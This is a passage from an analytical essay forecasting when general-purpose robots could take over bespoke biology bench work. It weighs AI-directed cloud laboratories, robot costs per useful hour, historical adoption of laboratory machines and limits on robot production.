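A script can also run without errors and still ruin the experiment. PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, is so sensitive that a liquid handler must take a fresh tip between samples. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a checker that gives a language model a list of such rules and has it identify every well where a script breaks one. Users can cover a new type of experiment by adding rules to a file, without changing the program.

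Ginkgo takes a similar approach. Kelly says its scientists twice sent sealed plates to a pipetting robot, and the pipette got stuck in the seal. He decided that scientists should instead submit written protocols through the AI coding tools Claude Code or Codex. If the AI sends a sealed plate, staff will add a note to its instructions telling it not to. This should work well for mistakes that recur, but an unusual protocol is more likely to go wrong in a way that no existing note covers.

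Set-up seems to be getting faster for work that suits the machines. At an open day in February 2026, Ginkgo asked several conference-goers to suggest experiments, which they could type in plain language. When visitors arrived that afternoon, the laboratory was running dozens of experiments at once, according to Scientific American. Ginkgo organised the demonstration and may have favoured easy suggestions, but set-up within an afternoon is still much faster than set-up that takes 40 hours of engineering.

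Some set-up has to be physical, however good the software gets. Kelly notes that people adjust their thumb pressure when a liquid is thick, because they can see whether the pipette is working. Smith and colleagues had to test liquids by hand to choose the dispenser's settings for each one. An AI model could suggest which settings to try first, but a person or machine would still have to dispense the liquid and measure it.

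### Tissue, animals and unusual instruments

Ginkgo's track carries only plates of a standard size, so it can't move a mouse, a plant or a piece of liver. A person has to dissect tissue before any of it can go into a well. Of the bespoke tasks in Carroll's PhD, a plate reader could probably have profiled the fabric dyes, but a person would still have had to buy the coconut and cross the *Arabidopsis* plants.

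Even plate-based experiments need preparation. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes software that divides the steps of a protocol between a person and an automated instrument. The instrument pipettes, incubates, washes and measures, while the person dilutes the reagents and samples, coats the plates and fills the reservoirs. A better-equipped laboratory could automate the dilutions, but each step added to the automation needs more machinery and engineering.

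The range of instruments is another limit. Ginkgo Bioworks launched its cloud laboratory with just over 70 instruments, while Nautilus estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 are in use. Kelly describes connecting a thousand rarely used instruments as his first big problem. Companies tend to connect instruments one at a time. In October 2026, for instance, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that its cell-imaging instrument was being added to Ginkgo's laboratory.

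At one new instrument a week, a rate chosen only for illustration, covering 8,000 would take more than 150 years. No laboratory needs all of them, since many do the same job, but bespoke work is more likely than routine work to need an unusual one. Some machines don't accept commands from a computer. Researchers at the A-Lab, the self-driving materials laboratory in Berkeley, once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that their robots could start it, whereas a general-purpose robot would press the button itself.

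Moving samples between machines is easier, as long as the samples are in plates. Kelly sees no future for humanoids in laboratories, because he thinks people there mainly move samples around and a track does this more reliably. He is probably right that tracks move plates more reliably, but carrying samples is a small part of the work of someone who operates on mice.

Shared machines also create queues. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some of the protein mixtures stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. A ten-hour delay would harm many living cultures. More machines or better scheduling could solve this problem without any progress in robot hands.

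### Redesigning experiments to suit the machines

These limits would matter less if biologists changed their experiments to suit the machines. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory charges as little as $39 a run. If scientists could get an answer overnight at that price, they might choose an experiment that fits on a plate over one that takes a week at the bench. Biologists would then do less bespoke work, even if no robot had learned to do it.

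Scientists already make such changes. In the protein study, identical mixtures at first gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted several ingredients so that the dispenser, which moves droplets with sound, could measure them more accurately. They also replaced an ingredient to reduce clumping. The typical variation then fell to 17%. The drug company Recursion has organised much of its research around photographing cells in 1,536-well plates, and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week.

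People who get rapid answers also "tend to ask different questions", according to Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab. AI models that design experiments could adapt even more readily, since they have no preferred bench techniques. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients for the protein mixtures. Staff couldn't buy most of the enzymes it suggested, so it optimised the recipe without them.

A more convenient experiment may give a different result. The recipe that cost $422 per gram produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in 384-well plates, probably because the mixture got less oxygen in the plates. Of the six best recipes, it was the cheapest in tubes but had the lowest average yield in plates. The plates were good enough to find promising recipes, but the researchers needed the manual tests to identify the best one.

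Mahajan gives a more serious warning from drug discovery. In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice and discovered the sulfonamide antibiotics. Seven decades later, the drug company GSK ran 67 automated screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins and found nothing worth testing in patients. The proteins suited the machines much better than mice would have, but unlike tests in mice, the screens couldn't show whether a drug worked in a living body.

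Redesigning experiments for specialised machines will probably replace a good deal of bench work with cells, DNA and proteins, but much less of the work with animals, plants and intact tissue, where biologists often want to study the whole organism. Nobody has measured how the hours of bespoke work divide between these two kinds. Redesign will often be difficult even for molecular work, since very few of the papers that Groth and Cox surveyed used only methods that automated laboratories offered.

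### Whether this route counts as general-purpose automation

Linked machines directed by AI wouldn't meet the working definition of general-purpose automation. AI models may soon replace most of the hand-written programming, but a procedure that needed a new instrument or a new kind of sample would still require engineering. The capability test also requires an unmodified laboratory, which excludes one built around carts and a track. So even a very successful version of Ginkgo's system wouldn't end the capability stage.

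It would probably have little effect on when that stage ends. General-purpose robots would benefit from the same software for translating protocols and catching mistakes, but investors might put less money into robot hands if linked machines already did the most profitable work. Both effects look small compared with the uncertainty about manipulation.

Linked machines could delay the adoption date. Suppose biologists do 100 hours of bespoke work, and general-purpose robots would eventually take over 30 of them, which passes the 25% threshold. If linked machines take over 25 of those 30 hours first, 75 bespoke hours remain, because the adoption measure excludes work that specialised machines already do. The robots then do 5 of those 75 hours, or about 7%, which is far below the threshold even though machines of all kinds still do 30 of the original 100 hours. The hours left for the robots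 are also the hardest ones.

If specialised machines directed by AI models succeed, machines of any kind could be doing a quarter of today's hours of bespoke laboratory work before any robot passes the capability test. The date they reach that share is more useful than the date of the test to readers who mainly want to know when manual work will stop holding biology back.

The two routes could also be combined. Much of the manual work in the protein study was preparing supplies and loading machines. A robot that could only open tubes, fill reservoirs and load plates would be far less capable than a trained technician, but it could take over much of the work that people still do when machines are linked.

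## From a working robot to a product laboratories can buy

A robot could pass the capability test with its developers on hand and a budget that no laboratory could match. A company would then have to turn it into a product that biologists can buy, switch on and trust. Rethink Robotics, Rodney Brooks's former company, tried to do this for simpler work with Baxter, a two-armed robot released around 2012. Baxter cost about $20,000 to $30,000, and people who weren't roboticists could program it to pick up and stack objects, but Rethink closed in 2018. According to Matthew Gombolay, a Georgia Tech robotics professor interviewed in *The Future of Lab Robotics*, the springs that made Baxter's motors safe around people also made the robot inaccurate.

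### What buyers need beyond a demonstration

A laboratory needs a robot that works for months, and a short trial can't show that. DYNA's napkin-folding robot succeeded 99.4% of the time over 24 hours, which still left about five failures. A napkin can be refolded, but a robot that drops cells may ruin a month of a biologist's work. A company also has to test how often its robots break down. To be 95% confident that they average less than one breakdown per 1,000 hours, it has to run them for about 3,000 hours in total without a breakdown. Ten new robots working around the clock could do this in under two weeks, but the test wouldn't show how well a gripper works after two years of wear.

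The robot also has to be safe near people. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* describes a small delivery robot at Medra, Michelle Lee's company, that kept clipping chairs and leaving them spinning. Those collisions were harmless, but an arm that hit someone while holding a needle or an infectious sample could injure or infect them. Safety is hard to combine with precision. Baxter had springs in its joints, and a joint that gives way when it hits a person also tends to give way when it presses on a stiff cap.

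Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) reports that connecting a laboratory's instruments typically takes weeks or months, because most devices don't communicate with each other and specialists have to build each link. The standard gives AI models a common way to operate devices, and Anthropic says it cuts the work to hours or minutes. The first laboratories and manufacturers got access in August. The standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, but ordinary centrifuges often lack one.

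Gombolay says buyers usually need a robotics company to advise them, write the control software, and install and tune the robot, and that this fixed cost can stop them from buying. Even a small automated system can need an automation engineer after installation, and an ordinary laboratory doesn't have one. Scientific American reports that one microbiologist and one automation engineer run a $1 million set-up for studying microbes from cattle.

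Buyers also need to know whether they can trust the results. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported making dozens of new materials within days. It later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. In biology, a handling mistake can look like a finding. Michelle Lee told Core Memory about a customer who tested whether some antibodies would stick to their target and found no binding. Medra's software narrowed the problem to two possible causes and proposed an extra mixing step, and binding rose to more than 70%. This was a success, as Lee says, but a customer with no reason to expect binding might have believed the first result and thrown away good antibodies. A product would need to include samples with known answers in its runs, so that customers could tell a real lack of binding from bad mixing.

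### Medra's case for ordinary instruments

Medra buys general-purpose robot arms like those Toyota uses on its production lines and teaches them to use instruments made for people. Michelle Lee's main argument for this is price. She told Nautilus that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and a normal one $2,000, although the difference is "really just software". The price stays high because manufacturers such as Thermo Fisher would sell too few fully automated instruments to justify large production runs. One robot that can use many cheap instruments removes the need for the automated ones.

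If every instrument had the same price gap as the centrifuge, each would save $78,000, and a robot costing an assumed $150,000 with installation would pay for itself with two instruments. But these are the company's prices for a single example, which it may have chosen because the gap is so large. "Just software" is also too simple, because an automated centrifuge has to stop its rotor in a known position and open where a gripper can reach. Medra's arms use a wrist camera to read the rotor's angle, which works well if the arm can also work the lid. The low-cost arms in the *BioProVLA-Agent* tests opened the centrifuge lid only 57% of the time.

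Companies have automated a few hundred of an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, or perhaps 3% to 5%. Core Memory reports that about 5% of the instruments on a scientist's bench can be automated by standard means. Both figures seem to come from Medra, so they don't confirm each other. They are also a poor measure of how much work is affected, because a micropipette that biologists use all day counts the same as a machine that only ten laboratories own.

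Medra's claims about its robots have changed too. In September 2025, Medra said its platform could automate up to 70% of the instruments scientists use. Core Memory instead reports that Michelle Lee expects the technology, if it succeeds, to automate 75% of biotech tasks. Neither figure is a measured success rate.

Medra's San Francisco laboratory opened in April 2026 and has about 100 arms, each beside an instrument. More than 85% of customers ask for something the company has never done before, and it took three months to go from no systems in the building to 100 arms running antibody-binding tests. This is good evidence that Medra can set up quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do many types of experiment, since running one type on 100 arms is easier than running 100 types. The system can't tell one colourless liquid from another, and people still open the boxes and load the supplies.

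### What companies sell now

Medra began with a standard cell-culture box, which Michelle Lee tried to sell from 2022 to 2024. Every laboratory wanted the work done differently, and she ended all the pilots. Medra now configures its robots for each customer. By December 2025 it had raised $63 million and signed an agreement with the drug company Genentech, according to Bloomberg's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025). In June 2026, Medra was offering its system at customers' sites or remotely, with selected remote projects in a closed trial.

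Ginkgo sells its modular carts mainly to large organisations. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington state. For the same money, a laboratory could employ ten technicians at $50 an hour for about 50 years. Smaller customers can share such equipment through Ginkgo's cloud service, which gets a handful of new inquiries a day, according to Scientific American.

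Opentrons makes benchtop liquid handlers. Opentrons (2026) says it has deployed more than 10,000 robots in universities and drug companies, so laboratories will buy robots in large numbers if they are small and simple enough. Mahajan notes in *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* that the company set out to make automation cheap, and that cheap hardware brings problems such as pipette tips that don't sit properly and positions that drift. The startup Zeon Systems is trying to correct such errors with cameras and AI, which could make a less precise robot good enough.

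| Approach | Company | What it sells | Scale | Main limit for bespoke tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms using ordinary instruments | Medra | Laboratories on site, or remote experiments | About 100 arms and five customers in its own laboratory | People load supplies; it can't distinguish clear liquids |
| Modular carts | Ginkgo | Systems for institutions, and a cloud service | One system cost $47 million; more than 100 instruments can connect | Samples have to fit on plates |
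| Benchtop robots | Opentrons | Liquid handlers | More than 10,000 deployed | Mostly pipetting |
| Remote service | Emerald Cloud Lab | Experiments that customers specify in code | About 170 employees | Customers have to ship samples and use its methods |

Opentrons has come closest to selling robots as ordinary laboratory equipment, while Medra attempts the widest range of work. A general-purpose product would have to be as easy to buy as an Opentrons robot and do a much wider range of work than Medra has yet shown.

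### What happened to the first cloud laboratories

Max Hodak co-founded Transcriptic in 2012. In an early talk (*Max Hodack Transcriptic*, diyhpl.us), he said that forming hypotheses and interpreting results were creative, but that bench work was not very creative and took up most of a biologist's time. Transcriptic would be a cloud laboratory that did the bench work for its customers. Software Engineering Daily's *Robot Cloud Lab with Max Hodak* suggested that Transcriptic could do for biology what Amazon's rented computers had done for software.

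The company grew at first. In July 2018 the drug maker Eli Lilly chose it to run a robotic laboratory in San Diego, and in 2019 the company merged with 3Scan, an automated microscopy startup, to become Strateos. The laboratory opened in January 2020, and Eli Lilly (2020) called it the first cloud laboratory to combine automated biology and chemistry in a closed loop. Strateos raised another $56 million in 2021, according to its *News and Media*. By April 2023 it had more than 200 instruments at two sites in California. Their uses included drug discovery, cell and gene therapies and synthetic biology, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023).

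That month, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on designing automated laboratories at customers' own sites, because drug companies wanted these. Mahajan says the company folded the same year. In September 2024, Lilly sold most of the San Diego laboratory to Arctoris, a contract research company that moved the automation to Oxford (Fierce Biotech, *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*). Arctoris took the biology equipment, and another company, SpiroChem, took the chemistry equipment (Arctoris, 2024). The machines were evidently still useful, though the original arrangement had lasted less than five years.

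Emerald Cloud Lab started two years after Transcriptic with a similar offer and is still operating. It planned 30 layoffs at its California headquarters in April 2023, according to PharmaLive's *Layoff tracker 2023* (2023). Five days earlier, the company had registered a $5 million laboratory renovation in Austin with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, so the cuts may partly reflect a move. Many other biotech companies also cut staff that spring, so the layoffs are poor evidence about robots. Emerald also helped design a $40 million cloud laboratory for Carnegie Mellon University. The laboratory was planned to run more than 100 experiments at once, according to Lab Manager's *This lab allows scientists to conduct experiments remotely at any time*.

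People who know the industry mostly blame the service rather than the robots. Automation engineers told Mahajan that the machines of that time weren't very different from today's. Shelby Newsad, an investor, thinks the early companies offered too many kinds of experiment to make any one of them easy. Keoni Gandall, who later founded a robot company, said that a Transcriptic customer had to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to the facility, pay to have it moved into suitable tubes and then set up the rest of the procedure. By that point, the customer might as well have done the experiment themselves. Another user, Brian Naughton, found it hard and sometimes expensive to work out remotely whether a failure was his fault or Transcriptic's.

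Plasmidsaurus made the opposite choice. Customers mail it a tube of DNA and get the sequence back, and Mahajan says it dominates that market. Newsad's explanation fits this contrast, but it is worrying for general-purpose robots, whose appeal is that they do many things. A robot in the customer's own laboratory would at least avoid the shipping, and the biologist could walk over and see what went wrong.

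### Japan's Maholo

Maholo is an earlier attempt at a general-purpose laboratory robot. The Japanese robot maker Yaskawa and a national research institute, AIST, developed it in the early 2010s. It has two jointed arms on a fixed body and uses ordinary pipettes and dishes, so its designers had much the same idea as Michelle Lee. The robot that tested 143 ways of culturing retinal cells was a Maholo.

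Maholo repeats movements that engineers have programmed, with each piece of equipment in a known place, so a new protocol needs new programming. Its human-like arms make it physically versatile but not easy to use, and it hasn't become ordinary laboratory equipment. Robot foundation models could remove much of the programming, which is the best reason to expect the next such robot to do better.

### What a useful hour costs

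A competitive price depends on much more than what the robot costs to buy. Let a useful hour be the amount of bench work that a technician does in one hour. Its cost is then

C = [(P/L + M)/H + u × w] / s

P is the purchase price including installation, L is the lifetime in years, and M is the yearly cost of maintenance and software. H is the number of hours the robot works in a year, which depends on its uptime and how much work there is. Each robot hour takes u hours of human supervision at an hourly cost of w, and s is the robot's speed as a fraction of a technician's. The formula leaves out failed attempts because a robot that matches a technician's success rate wastes about as much, though one that fails more often would cost more.

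Suppose a robot costs $150,000, lasts five years and needs $20,000 a year for maintenance and software. It works 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day, at a quarter of a technician's speed, and needs three minutes of supervision an hour. A technician costs $50 an hour, including benefits. Each hour of robot operation then costs $12.50, of which $10 is for the machine and $2.50 is for supervision. The robot takes four hours to do what a technician does in one, so the same work costs $50 either way. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

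| Change | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| Half a technician's speed | $25 |
| A tenth of a technician's speed | $125 |
| 12 minutes of supervision an hour | $80 |
| Only 2,000 working hours a year | $110 |
| Lifetime of two years | $86 |
| Purchase price of $300,000 | $74 |

Doubling the purchase price raises the cost by about 50%, and slowing the robot to a tenth of human speed raises it by 150%. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so the first robot to pass the capability test could easily be too expensive even if its arms were cheap.

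Even a free robot costs more than a technician if the share of its time that needs supervision is larger than s. At a tenth of human speed, the limit is six minutes of supervision an hour. The laundry robot that ran without human control 92% of the time needed nearly five, which would use up $40 of the $50, not counting the cost of the robot itself.

A laboratory also has to keep the robot busy. In the first example, the robot does 1,250 hours of useful work a year, and a small laboratory may not have that much suitable work. Sharing a robot or renting time on one would help, and a remote service could run robots overnight for many customers. The working definition allows renting, so a service that accepts custom tasks at a competitive price could complete the product stage before anyone can buy the robot.

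### How long the product stage may take

No laboratory robot has passed the capability test, so there is no direct precedent for how long this stage will take. Ginkgo's Jason Kelly compares lab automation to self-driving cars and told Scientific American that his laboratory is about where Waymo was five years ago. Waymo's history gives a rough idea of how long it takes to turn a first success into a service. The company took five years to go from sending a passenger out alone on public roads in 2015 to opening a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. A laboratory robot could take less time, because it doesn't endanger pedestrians and can practise on worthless samples. It could also take longer, because the product stage ends only when the price is competitive, while Waymo could open its service even if it lost money on rides.

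Building a facility has taken less time than finding a product people want. Strateos and Lilly took about 18 months from contract to launch, and Medra built its laboratory in 77 days. But Medra needed about four years from its founding to get five customers into that laboratory, including two years spent on the cell-culture boxes. Baxter and Maholo show that a robot that looks capable may never become a common product. During the Covid pandemic, Gombolay thought another robot like Baxter might transform small-scale laboratory work in five to ten years.

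Three years seems a reasonable central estimate for the product stage, with an 80% interval from six months to eight years. It could take as little as six months if the first robot to pass the test used ordinary arms, worked at a third of human speed or better, and belonged to a company that already ran experiments for customers. It could take eight years or more if the robot needed expensive new hands that wore out quickly to pass the test, or was so slow that engineers had to redesign it.

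Companies can do much of the work before any robot passes the test. They can connect instruments, train repair staff, build remote facilities and sell less capable robots, and Medra and Opentrons are already doing some of this. Checks on reliability, supervision and the accuracy of results need something close to the final system. If the whole job would take about five years, as it did for Waymo, perhaps two of those years could overlap with the capability stage. The three-year estimate already allows for this overlap, so subtracting it again would make the forecast too early. A longer capability stage would give companies more time to prepare and would probably leave less work for the product stage.

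## How quickly laboratories would adopt the robots

Laboratories could go on doing most bench work by hand for years after a good robot went on sale, as they have with liquid handlers. SPT Labtech's *The State of Automated Pipetting 2022* (2022) reports that 70% of laboratory professionals still pipetted by hand for more than an hour a day even when they had automated tools. SPT Labtech sells such tools and has an interest in a high figure, but the figure still shows why the adoption stage is measured in hours of work, since a laboratory may own a robot and hardly use it.

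### Where automation is common and where it is rare

Hospital laboratories and drug-screening groups automated long ago, while university biologists still do most of their work by hand. Holland and Davies (2020), in *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory*, call this the "automation gap". They note that most of the expensive machines in a university laboratory do things people can't, such as spinning samples at high speed, and that machines that replace manual work are much rarer. Automated cell culture systems had been on sale for more than 18 years by 2020 and would save researchers many hours, but a complete system could cost over $1 million and hardly any research laboratories had one. The main users were organisations that grow and store cells in bulk.

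The gap remained in 2026, according to *OSCAR*, a paper on an open-source laboratory robot. Recent usage figures come mostly from industry. In the Pistoia Alliance's survey *Lab of the Future 2025* (2025), cited in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026), 49% of respondents reported robotics or automation in their company's laboratories. The survey had 206 respondents from drug companies, biotech, software, services, universities and non-profits. Respondents could presumably answer yes even if their company had only one liquid handler.

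Another survey is only weak evidence of a trend away from manual work, because the mix of respondents changed. The laboratory software company Cenevo (2026) found that a third of laboratories still relied on manual operations in January 2026. The share had been more than half in a survey a year earlier by Titian Software and Labguru, the two companies that became Cenevo. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents who worked at universities fell from 21% to 14%, and the share at small drug and biotech companies fell from 29% to 18%. If everyone in those two groups relied on manual work and nobody else did, the total would have fallen from 50% to 32% without any laboratory changing. The real split can't be that extreme, but the change in respondents could explain some of the drop.

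Drug companies also do a lot by hand outside their screening groups. *From bench to bedside* (Cardoso, Kinscher and colleagues, 2023), written for the consultancy McKinsey, describes the normal drug-research laboratory as a collection of separate benchtop devices, with staff carrying samples between them. In a survey by the software firm Benchling, 27% of small drug companies said they were adopting robotics and automation, according to Digitalisation World's *Benchling report reveals diverging AI strategies between large and small biopharma*. Their main worry was whether it would pay for itself. So the use of automation differs between repetitive work and other work, as well as between universities and industry.

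### Why universities automate less

Money is the biggest obstacle, and the way universities get it makes robots harder to buy. A factory manager can justify a machine by showing that it will earn more than it costs. Holland and Davies point out that a professor has to argue that it will increase "research output", which nobody can measure well. Grants usually last five years at most, and applicants have to list large equipment before the project starts, when they often don't know which protocols they will need. *OSCAR* adds that proprietary reagents and service contracts can cost as much as the equipment.

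The people who know which steps to automate are mostly PhD students and junior researchers on short contracts. A student who spends a year building an automated protocol may leave before it saves any time.

Trainees are also cheap. Holland and Davies write that professors tend to prefer hiring people to buying equipment, partly because training people is one of a university's purposes. Undergraduates often do repetitive work in exchange for experience. This matters a lot for the forecast because the product stage requires only that a robot cost no more than a technician. If a student costs the laboratory $20 an hour (an assumption), a robot that matches a technician at $50 an hour costs two and a half times as much as the student. A professor might still buy it to let the student do more interesting work.

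Space and supplies cause smaller problems. A large machine takes up a bench where somebody could be working. Different brands of plastic tube vary slightly in size, by too little for a person to notice but enough to cause trouble for a rigid gripper. Some manufacturers also design their machines to accept only their own tips or cartridges.

### Why laboratories leave robots idle

Many laboratories that bought robots have stopped using them. In *The Future of Labs is Autonomous, Not Just Automated*, Ginkgo's Jason Kelly blames designs that suit only one or two workflows, which leave the robots unused when the scientists' work changes. Kelly is selling an alternative, but King agrees that small changes in equipment or supplies can require a lot of reprogramming.

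Flexible machines have disappointed users too. *Wanted*, a 2015 article, says that general-purpose liquid handlers, designed to suit every application, "please no one". Ordinary users found them hard to operate and prone to crashing, and customising them was slow and expensive. The article recommended building more special-purpose robots. A general-purpose robot could fail in the same way if it did a thousand tasks, each a little worse than the user needed.

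Even a liquid handler that works well needs a person to lay out its tips, plates and reagents before each run. Qiu and colleagues built a checker that uses a webcam costing about $60 to compare the layout with the protocol within seconds. Someone still has to spend several minutes putting everything in place and correcting any mistakes, so pipetting by hand may be quicker for a small job.

It is hard to say how much robots stand idle. Bioscience Today's *Doing more with less in R&D* attributes to McKinsey an estimate that drug and biotech companies use their laboratory equipment at about 35% of capacity. This estimate covers equipment of all kinds, and equipment can be worth buying even if it is often idle. But in the earlier price example, a robot that worked only 35% of the hours in a year would cost about $75 per useful hour instead of $50.

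A general-purpose robot would remove the obstacles that come from rigid machines, but few of those that come from how universities spend money.

| Obstacle | Effect of a general-purpose robot |
|---|---|
| Protocols keep changing | Mostly removes it, since nobody has to reprogram the robot |
| Plasticware varies | Mostly removes it, if the hands adapt as a person's do |
| The person who ran the machine leaves | Mostly removes it, if a newcomer can give instructions in words |
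| Too little of any one task | Reduces it, because the robot can do many tasks |
| Lack of space | Reduces it, if one robot replaces several machines |
| Short grants and limits on equipment spending | Leaves it, unless laboratories can rent |
| Cheap trainee labour | Leaves it until the robot costs much less than a technician |
| Reluctance to trust results from a machine | Leaves it at first |

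Reluctance to automate may be weaker than it sounds. Kelly cites a survey of materials researchers in which most wanted to automate the slowest steps of their work, and over a quarter would be comfortable automating all of it. They worried more about inflexible equipment than about their jobs. Holland and Davies suggest that short contracts also reduce hostility, since a researcher who is leaving soon will see the machine as replacing their successor.

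### How long earlier machines took to spread

The AutoAnalyzer is the most encouraging precedent. Leonard Skeggs, a biochemist in Cleveland, had a working version in the early 1950s. It pumped blood samples through a tube with air bubbles between them, added reagents and measured the colour. The company Technicon began selling it in 1957, and by the late 1960s such machines were common in large hospital laboratories. Adoption therefore took about ten years from the first sale and more than fifteen from the first working machine. But hospitals ran the same few tests on many samples and could calculate what they saved on each. *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory*, from October 2026, warns that clinical laboratories with small or mixed workloads may gain less from automation and pay disproportionately for it.

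Drug companies had a similarly strong reason to automate screening. *Engineering biology and automation* dates the need to the mid-1980s, when companies had large collections of microbes to test for antibiotics. In the early 1990s the best laboratories could test 2,500 compounds a week, so testing a collection of 250,000 took about two years. Any company that could test faster had an advantage. Robotic screening was routine at large drug companies by about 2000, roughly fifteen years after the need became clear.

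The Zymate resembled a general-purpose robot much more closely. Zymark, a Massachusetts company, introduced it in 1982 as a small arm that could swap hands and carry samples between instruments. Industrial laboratories used it, mainly to prepare samples for chemical analysis, but it never became common in university laboratories. As with Maholo, someone had to program each procedure, so its failure to spread is weak evidence about how widely laboratories would adopt a robot that can understand instructions.

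Delivery robots and driverless cars are better comparisons in one respect, because they have to cope with unfamiliar situations. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Timothy Lee recalls visiting a university six years earlier to see Starship's robots, which deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs, the human labour needed to keep the robots going, and thin profits. He also expects Waymo to need years more before most taxis are driverless.

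| Machine | Start | Extent of adoption | Years | Similarity to a general-purpose laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAnalyzer | Working in the early 1950s, on sale in 1957 | Common in large hospital laboratories by the late 1960s | Over 15, or about 10 from first sale | Low; a few tests repeated constantly |
| Screening robots | Need clear by the mid-1980s | Routine at large drug companies by about 2000 | About 15 | Low; huge batches |
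| Zymate arm | On sale in 1982 | Never common on university benches | Over 40 | High in body, low in ease of use |
| Liquid handlers | On sale by the late 1980s | Common in industry, but users still pipette by hand | Over 35 | Moderate; set-up takes effort |
| Automated cell culture | On sale by 2002 | Rare in research laboratories in 2020 | Over 18 | Moderate; expensive and inflexible |
| Starship robots | Working well by about 2020 | Much larger company, but not everywhere by 2026 | 6 so far | Moderate; simple task, thin profits |
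| Waymo cars | First solo passenger in 2015 | Still a minority of taxis in 2026 | 11 so far | Moderate; regulators and public roads |

The machines that spread within about fifteen years did one repetitive job for organisations that could measure the benefit. More flexible machines took longer or never spread. Most of these slower machines were expensive or hard to set up, and a robot that passes the product stage will, by definition, be neither. The adoption stage should therefore be shorter than the record of flexible laboratory machines suggests. It may not be very short, though, because Starship's robots did not spread very quickly even though they were already easy to use.

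### Whether factories could build enough robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Arm production was doubling only about every eight years. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, a rate Denain and Rivière regard as anomalous, but from a very small base, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

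Past jumps in demand, such as those for American fighter planes in the Second World War and drones after the invasion of Ukraine, suggest how much production could speed up. In the most comparable cases, the multiple by which output grew each year rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened to robotic arms, production could double every 10 to 16 months, after an initial delay to build new factories. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and usually more than two years in the West, though converting a car plant can be quicker.

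The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world's 2025 supply would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought reducers. Denain and Rivière expect that limit to rise. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million a year is plausible.

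Nobody seems to have counted how many robots biology would need, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose two million people worldwide each do 1,000 hours of bespoke bench work a year. A quarter of that work would take 500 million hours. The robot in the earlier price example does 1,250 hours of useful work a year, so laboratories would need 400,000 robots to do that quarter. The number of people could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 200,000 to 800,000 robots. If each robot worked twice as fast, laboratories would need half as many.

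If laboratories bought 400,000 two-armed robots over eight years, they would need 100,000 arms a year, or about 18% of the number produced in 2025. That is a large share for one small industry, but manageable with eight years to expand production. If the robots were humanoids, laboratories would need 50,000 a year, which is three times world production in 2025 but about 2% to 3% of the rate Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable for 2030.

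Demand from other buyers could still delay adoption by laboratories. A robot that can follow an unfamiliar biology protocol could probably also do many warehouse and factory jobs, and a manufacturer may prefer one order for 10,000 identical robots to orders from 10,000 laboratories that each need help. But laboratories could outbid warehouses for the same robot, because replacing an hour of a technician's time at $50 saves twice as much as replacing an hour of warehouse work at, say, $25.

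Buyers would compete hardest for hands. Denain and Rivière's estimates are for a robot whose hands are not very dexterous. Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators (motors that move joints) per hand, and if the industry copied that design, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Existing factories may also be unable to make enough of the tiny reducers used in fingers. If bench work needs hands like these, a shortage could delay adoption by a year or two. With simple grippers, supply would probably not be the main limit.

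A shortage of people to install and support the robots seems more likely to last. Fox and Martens say shared facilities already struggle to find staff who understand laboratory science, software and robotics, and that companies often outbid universities for them. If each engineer installed 25 robots a year, installing 50,000 a year would take 2,000 engineers, not counting those needed for repairs. A robot that needed little installation would avoid much of this problem.

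### Who would buy first

AI companies and large drug companies would probably be the first buyers. They have money and engineers, and getting a result earlier can be worth far more to them than the work costs. The US national laboratory that bought Ginkgo's $47 million system got 97 robots, according to Kelly, which works out to about $485,000 per robot, including the rest of the system. Few professors could pay that much.

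These buyers could also raise the robots' share of bespoke work without replacing anyone. If people do 100 hours of bespoke work and a company's robots add 34 hours that nobody would otherwise have done, robots do just over a quarter of the total. An AI company that wanted a great deal of varied biological data could do this on a large scale even if no university laboratory changed how it worked.

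Central facilities, which run expensive equipment for a whole university, could bring robots to laboratories that can't buy their own. Sharing would spread a robot's cost over many grants, and the facility would outlast any one project. But Fox and Martens recommend that such facilities start with standardised work that many researchers need, which is nearly the opposite of bespoke work. They also advise testing each automated method against the manual one before offering it. A facility could do that for 20 common procedures, but not for thousands of rare ones. For those, scientists would have to trust the robot's general competence, as they trust a new technician's after a few months.

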